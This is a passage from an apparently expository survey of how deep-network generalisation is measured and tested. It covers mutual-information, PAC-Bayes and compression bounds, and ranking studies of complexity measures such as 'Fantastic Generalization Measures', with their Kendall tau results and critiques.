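With so few runs, chance patterns can look like information. Suppose a network always classifies one image in a pair correctly and gets the other right about half the time, regardless of the coin toss. The true information is zero, but with 30 runs this pair contributes a term of about 0.15, on average, to the mean in the square-root bound. Hellström and Durisi note that their estimates may be too high for this reason, especially when the true information is low. For a bound, overestimating is safer than underestimating, but 30 runs can also miss a rare dependence, so the result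 is still an estimate.

Measuring evaluated CMI requires a ghost example for every training example, which limits the size of the training set. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 labelled images in total, so the training set can contain at most 30,000 of them, rather than the usual 50,000. The largest experiment used 20,000. For a large language model, even 30 training runs would be prohibitively expensive.

Counting also fails when the losses on the whole pool are taken together, as the high-probability bounds require. Each run has its own list of coin tosses and usually its own table of losses, so 30 runs give an estimate of ln 30, or 3.4 nats, whatever the true value. With n = 4,000, the true value could be as high as 2,773 nats.

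### Upper bounds by construction

PAC-Bayes and code-length bounds avoid estimating information, because one can calculate the KL divergence between chosen Gaussians exactly and count the bits in an actual code. PAC-Bayes still requires an estimate of the average training error over Q. Because this error lies between 0 and 1, drawing 5,000 networks from Q is enough to estimate it to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

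The same approach gives upper bounds on mutual information. Hellström and Durisi point out that any chosen distribution, such as a PAC-Bayes prior, can replace the unknown marginal distribution in their bounds. For I(S;W), the average excess is the KL divergence of the true marginal from the chosen distribution, and nobody can compute it. Yang and colleagues note that a good prior is also hard to find in practice, because it has to capture complex dependencies among the weights.

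Hidden layers allow a similar trade-off. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that one can round a layer's outputs into bins and use the information in the rounded version, as long as one adds to the bound twice the largest change in loss that the rounding can cause. Wider bins lower the information but increase this added term, and the bound remains valid whichever bins one chooses.

The excess length of a code is also unknown. The length of the shortest program that produces a given file is called the file's Kolmogorov complexity, and no program can compute it for every file. If one could, a program shorter than a million bits could use it to find and output the first file with a complexity above a million bits, which is a contradiction. Yang and colleagues describe MDL as a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity.

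The excess can be large. For a language model with 247 million weights, requential coding used less than an eighth as many bits as a 4-bit code, and nobody knows how much shorter a code could be. McAllester and Stratos point out a similar difficulty with data, where a lower bound on the entropy of text would amount to a proof that no model, however powerful, could predict the text better than the bound allows.

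A short code proves that a model is simple, but a long code may reflect either a complex model or a poor code. The longer descriptions that Lotfi and colleagues obtained for wider image classifiers are therefore only weak evidence that larger networks are more complex, especially since larger language models had shorter requential codes than smaller ones at the same loss.

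## Tests against trained networks

Researchers cannot measure most of these information quantities exactly in a large network, so they usually test a computable stand-in against how trained networks behave. They can check whether a bound is numerically tight, whether a measure ranks networks correctly by generalisation gap, whether it rises when the data get harder, and whether it stays the same when the weights change but the predictions do not.

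A measure can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose two networks have population errors of 5% and 10%, and a method gives them bounds of 50% and 40%. Both bounds are valid, but they rank the networks in the wrong order. A measure can also rank networks perfectly without bounding their errors, because multiplying it by a positive number leaves the order unchanged. The numerical certificates from PAC-Bayes and compressed models concern only tightness.

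An ordinary test set does well on all four counts but doesn't explain why a network generalises. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) therefore looks for explanations between two extremes. At one extreme, the VC dimension ignores almost everything about the data and the training, and predicts generalisation poorly. At the other, a test-set estimate is accurate but depends on every detail of the trained weights and the data.

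### Scoring a ranking

Most ranking studies use Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. Suppose four networks have generalisation gaps of 5, 8, 12 and 20 percentage points, and a complexity measure gives them the values 30, 50, 40 and 90. Four networks form six pairs. In five of them, the network with the larger gap also has the larger value, and in one (8 and 12 points) the order is reversed. Kendall's τ is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total:

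τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

τ is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one, and about 0 for random guessing. Without ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs is (1 + τ)/2.

A single τ value can be misleading when the networks differ in several hyperparameters (settings such as depth or learning rate, chosen before training). *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) warns that τ treats all hyperparameters alike, so a measure can score well overall just because the study mixes different groups of networks.

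### The first large ranking study

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Three values for each of these seven hyperparameters gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10. With repeats and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they trained more than 10,000 networks and tested over 40 generalisation measures.

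The experiments trained each network until its cross-entropy loss was about 0.01. With a fixed number of training steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the ranking. The experiments left out data augmentation because it kept many networks from reaching this loss.

To deal with the mixing problem, they also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one hyperparameter. They averaged τ over the groups for each hyperparameter, then averaged the seven results to get a score they call Ψ. In their experiments, a measure that ordered networks perfectly by depth and otherwise guessed at random would have had a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

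Optimising a PAC-Bayes bound for thousands of networks would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used a simpler version. They added Gaussian noise to the trained weights and searched for the largest standard deviation, σ, that kept the training error at or below 10%. If the prior is centred on zero, the main term of the measure is the squared length of the weight vector divided by 4σ². The table gives results for CIFAR-10.

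| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to each weight's size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| PAC-Bayes, prior centred on zero | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Tolerance to random noise, relative to each weight's size | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes, prior centred on the initial weights | 0.064 | 0.066 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
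| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

(The path norm adds up the products of squared weights along every route through the network. A spectral norm is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input.)

The zero-centred PAC-Bayes measure ordered about 65% of pairs of networks correctly. The best measure, which is based on the most damaging change to the weights instead of a random one, ordered about 74% correctly. This measure scored slightly higher on Ψ than the noisy version of the true generalisation gap, but much lower on τ. The spectral bound tended to be larger for networks with smaller generalisation gaps.

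The choice of prior strongly affected the ranking. When Jiang and colleagues centred the prior on the initial weights, as Dziugaite and Roy had done for their non-vacuous bounds, the ranking was barely better than guessing. Even with the prior centred at zero, the measure did well only for some hyperparameters. Its average τ was 0.705 when the learning rate changed and 0.564 for weight decay, but −0.076 for dropout and −0.086 for width. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that sharpness-based measures, including PAC-Bayes, performed best overall and deserved further study.

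### Judging a measure by its worst failure

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging. They argued that if a theory claims to explain the effect of depth, good predictions about the learning rate should not make up for wrong predictions about depth.

They varied learning rate, depth, width, training-set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), which gave 1,000 settings. They trained each setting with ten random seeds and discarded the 300 runs, out of 10,000, that had not fitted the training data well enough. They then compared pairs of settings that differed in one hyperparameter. For each pair, they calculated how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap across the 100 combinations of seeds, ignoring differences too small to distinguish from noise in the test set. A measure's score was its highest error rate on any pair.

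All 24 measures failed completely. For each one, there was at least one pair of settings where its prediction was wrong every time.

The details are more informative than this verdict, because a maximum over thousands of comparisons does not show whether a measure failed once or many times. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although some based on weight norms increased with the size of the training set while the generalisation gap shrank. Failures were widespread when depth changed. A PAC-Bayes flatness measure that scales the noise to each weight did well when depth rose from three to four blocks of layers, but failed completely between four and five. Almost all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10. Width hardly affected the gap, and only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the noise filter.

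Dziugaite and colleagues also fitted one straight-line formula per measure to all the settings, to predict the size of the gap. Many of the formulas had a smaller worst-case error than a constant prediction, and those using flatness and path-norm measures were among the best. The formulas were scored on the networks they were fitted to, so the result shows that the measures contain useful information, but not that they could predict the gap for a new kind of network.

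The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, PAC-Bayes flatness and path norms did well on average, and spectral measures did badly. Some differences also come from the networks, since most networks in the earlier study used dropout and none in the later one did. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) also found that PAC-Bayes flatness measures that account for weight size had the best overall correlation with generalisation, but that many measures failed completely on at least one comparison.

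A 2020 competition, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, also scored complexity measures by how well they tracked the generalisation gap. *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* (2020) describes an entry that combined several simple measures of the network and the dataset, because the entrants doubted that a measure of any single aspect would be accurate enough. Such a combination may help in choosing a network, but a good score for it does not show why the network generalises.

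### Bottleneck measures and prequential regret

The largest direct comparison of the information measures uses 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Kawaguchi and colleagues designed the experiment in 2023 to test their bottleneck bound, and Yang and colleagues later used the same settings to test prequential regret. The networks cover only 27 settings, which combine three depths, three levels of weight decay and three batch sizes. Each setting has 20 repeats, with four seeds for each of five subsets of 15,000 images. The correlations include only networks with a training accuracy above 85%.

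Both teams report Pearson correlations as well as Kendall's τ. A Pearson correlation is high when the points lie close to a rising straight line, so curvature or a few extreme values can lower it even when the ranking is good. In the table, the loss gap is the difference in cross-entropy between test and training images, and the error gap is the difference in classification error.

| Measure | Pearson, loss gap | Pearson, error gap | Kendall, loss gap | Kendall, error gap |
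|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Bottleneck and encoder information combined, best layer | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| I(X;T\|Y), lowest layer value | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| I(X;T\|Y), average over layers | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Estimated I(S;W) | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The combined measure's Pearson correlation with the loss gap is four times that of the layer average, but the layer average ranks the networks slightly better. The poor result for I(S;W) may be due more to the estimator than to the quantity itself. Yang and colleagues blame the Gaussian approximation used to estimate it.

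Yang and colleagues computed only the regret figures and copied the others from the earlier paper, because they had used the same settings, seeds and image subsets. However, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained each network once, for 200 epochs. To compute the regret, Yang and colleagues trained each network in up to 40 stages on growing parts of the data, starting each stage from the weights of the previous one. The correlations in the table are therefore based on the generalisation gaps of two different sets of trained networks.

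They also computed regret for 99 networks trained on all 50,000 images of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The Pearson correlations were again about 0.9 or higher. Apart from repeats, 57 of these networks differ only in the amount of dropout. They left out the bottleneck measures because the estimates did not finish within 48 hours.

Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on a description length. Strong weight decay had kept their training accuracy below 25%, so the theorem linking regret to information in the weights does not apply to them. All the weight-decay runs used the same 34-layer network with three repeats per setting, so the three outliers may be repeats of a single setting. The outliers have low regret and a small generalisation gap, and points at the far end of a trend tend to raise a Pearson correlation.

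### Does regret already contain the gap?

A simpler possible explanation for the high correlations is that the loss gap is one of the terms in regret, so the two tend to correlate by construction.

The block sizes show how close regret per image is to the loss gap. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the training set grew geometrically from 100 images to 15,000. With 40 stages, the last block contains about 1,800 images, and the network predicts their labels after training on the other 13,200. Its loss on them is an ordinary validation loss for a network trained on 88% of the data. Earlier blocks add validation losses for smaller training sets. If the final training loss is close to zero, regret per image is the average of these losses, while the loss gap is almost the same as the test loss.

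Regret can therefore predict the gap well even if it is a poor measure of how much information the weights contain. One could test whether it adds anything by comparing it with the validation loss on the last block alone, but Yang and colleagues did not include this baseline. Their method has the practical advantage of needing no images beyond the training set, but so does setting aside part of the training set for validation.

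### Changing the training but not the test error

*Position*, the 2025 critique by Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis, examines fragility, which rankings can miss. They call a measure fragile if small changes to training can alter its value or reverse its trend while the test error stays about the same.

One experiment tracked the path norm of a ResNet-50 trained on increasing numbers of images, up to 50,000, from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and the same learning rate, the norm was around 0.1 and did not move in a consistent direction. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.001, the norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by a factor of about 10,000. The test-error curves were similar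 in all three cases.

The zero-centred PAC-Bayes measure was less erratic, but it also depended on the optimiser. After the network had fitted every training image, the measure kept rising under Adam and stayed flat under SGD, although further training barely changed the test error.

Zhang and Louis also calculated an instability score from runs with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight seeds. They compared pairs of networks with test errors within 1 percentage point of each other and calculated the typical ratio between the two networks' values on each measure. The ratio was about 2.9 for the path norm, 1.7 for the zero-centred PAC-Bayes measure and 1.09 for a version that scales the noise to each weight.

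This score can be misleading because a measure that hardly varies between any two networks also looks stable. The number of weights gets a perfect score, but Zhang and Louis stress that it is still a poor explanation of generalisation. Two networks with the same test error may also make different predictions, so a measure that gives them different values is not always at fault.

A stricter test changes the weights without changing any prediction. In networks with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant can leave the output unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that these networks compute the same function at every step of training if the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay is suitably adjusted as they do under ordinary training. The weights, however, become ever larger. In their experiments on MNIST, the path norms and PAC-Bayes measures grew by many orders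 of magnitude while the test error barely changed.

This result is puzzling for the PAC-Bayes measures. If multiplying all the weights by 10 doesn't change the network's outputs, the rescaled network should tolerate 10 times as much noise, and the ratio of weight length to noise should stay the same. The growth may therefore come from how the noise level was chosen rather than from PAC-Bayes itself. For example, the search for the noise level may have had an upper limit, or may have also added noise to the fixed output layer.

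### Making the data harder

Replacing more of the training labels with random ones should increase a complexity measure. With 10,000 training images, Adam and a learning rate of 0.01, the zero-centred PAC-Bayes measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.001, it stayed around 8 and followed a shallow U-shape. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, it was nearly flat at 12 to 13. Switching the optimiser changed the measure more than corrupting the labels did. Under SGD, the path norm fell with label noise at a learning rate of 0.001 but rose at 0.1.

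The same PAC-Bayes measure did not reflect differences in difficulty between datasets. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same hyperparameters. Test error differed clearly between the datasets and fell at different rates as the training set grew, but the PAC-Bayes curves were almost identical.

The function-space bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis uses the probability that a random network fits the training set. It ranked the datasets correctly, followed the slopes of their error curves and increased smoothly with label noise. The comparison is slightly uneven because the team computed this bound on two-class versions of the datasets. The bound also passes every test of stability under changes to the optimiser, because it does not depend on the optimiser.

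Shuffling pixels tests the function-space bound on tasks whose relative difficulty is known. Rearranging the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way makes the task no harder for a fully connected network, which takes no account of which pixels are neighbours. Its test error stayed at about 3% and its bound at 14.2%. When each image was randomly shuffled in a different way, which destroys the patterns, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%. A ResNet-50 relies on neighbouring pixels, so even the shared rearrangement raised its error from about 2% to about 5% and its bound from 10.1% to 17.0%.

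### What makes the compression bounds tight

Zhang and Louis also examined the separate terms of the 2022 compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, in which the compressed network's training error accounts for much of the total. As the training set grew, this error rose towards the compressed network's test error, while the KL divergence stayed almost constant on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bounds mainly reflect how well the network was compressed, not how the original network generalises.

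The criticism of the training error is convincing, because ordinary networks fit these training sets almost perfectly. The flat KL is harder to interpret. The compressed network has a fixed number of adjustable values, so its KL should stay roughly constant. This could even be a good sign, since a simple rule that works for 50,000 images should not need a longer description than one that works for 10,000. But if the compressed network also makes more training errors as the data grow, the constant length may just mean that the code cannot store what could be learned from the extra images.

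### Objections to the audit

One of the three objections Zhang and Louis discuss is that a measure ought to depend on the optimiser, because different optimisers can find functions that generalise differently. They agree that a measure should change when the predictions do, but they criticise measures that change a lot while predictions and test error stay about the same. They recommend comparing networks at matching points in training, such as when each first fits all the training images.

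Another objection is that researchers have already developed measures that correct for the scale of the weights. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested corrected versions and still found reversals. But their scores partly support the objection, because scaling the noise to each weight made the PAC-Bayes measure much more stable.

Critics could also say that the function-space bound is stable because it leaves out things that matter. Its calculation replaces the real network with an infinitely wide one, which cannot learn new features from the data as real networks do. The bound also does not cover the particular network that training produces. Zhang and Louis accept these limits and describe the bound as a tool for calibrating other measures. They would count it in favour of a measure based on the trained weights if that measure still tracked the error on tasks where feature learning is important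 and the function-space bound did not.

### Correlation and cause

A ranking study can provide stronger evidence against an explanation than for it. If a measure rises when only depth changes and the generalisation gap falls, the measure cannot explain the effect of depth in those networks. If the measure and the gap fall together, a hyperparameter may be affecting each separately. More dropout, for example, could lower both regret and the gap even if neither affected the other. Jiang and colleagues also warn that including networks trained on different proportions of random labels can produce a misleading correlation, because these networks differ in ways that normal networks do not.

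They tried to separate the two possibilities with conditional mutual information. For pairs of networks, they calculated how well the order of the networks on a measure predicts the order of their generalisation gaps, once up to two of the hyperparameters are known. Scores range from 0 to 1, and each is the lowest value over all choices of those hyperparameters. Worst-case sharpness relative to weight size scored 0.054 and the zero-centred PAC-Bayes measure scored 0.023. For comparison, the true gap with random noise of 5 percentage points scored 0.050. The test ignores direction, so the spectral bound scored 0.036 even though it tends to rank networks backwards. The test also leaves at least five hyperparameters uncontrolled, any of which could still affect both the measure and the gap.

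A valid bound can depend on a quantity that has no effect on generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Training finds the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A shorter vector means a wider margin, and there is a bound on the error that grows with the vector's length. But multiplying the trained weights by 10 changes none of the predictions, so the error stays the same. The length is a useful predictor of error only because training makes it reflect the data.

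A more direct test would be to add the measure to the training objective as a penalty and see whether the generalisation gap shrinks. Jiang and colleagues point out that a negative result would be hard to interpret. The added term may make training harder and so prevent the optimiser from reducing the measure. SGD may also already keep the measure low, and researchers cannot remove that tendency to create a control group.
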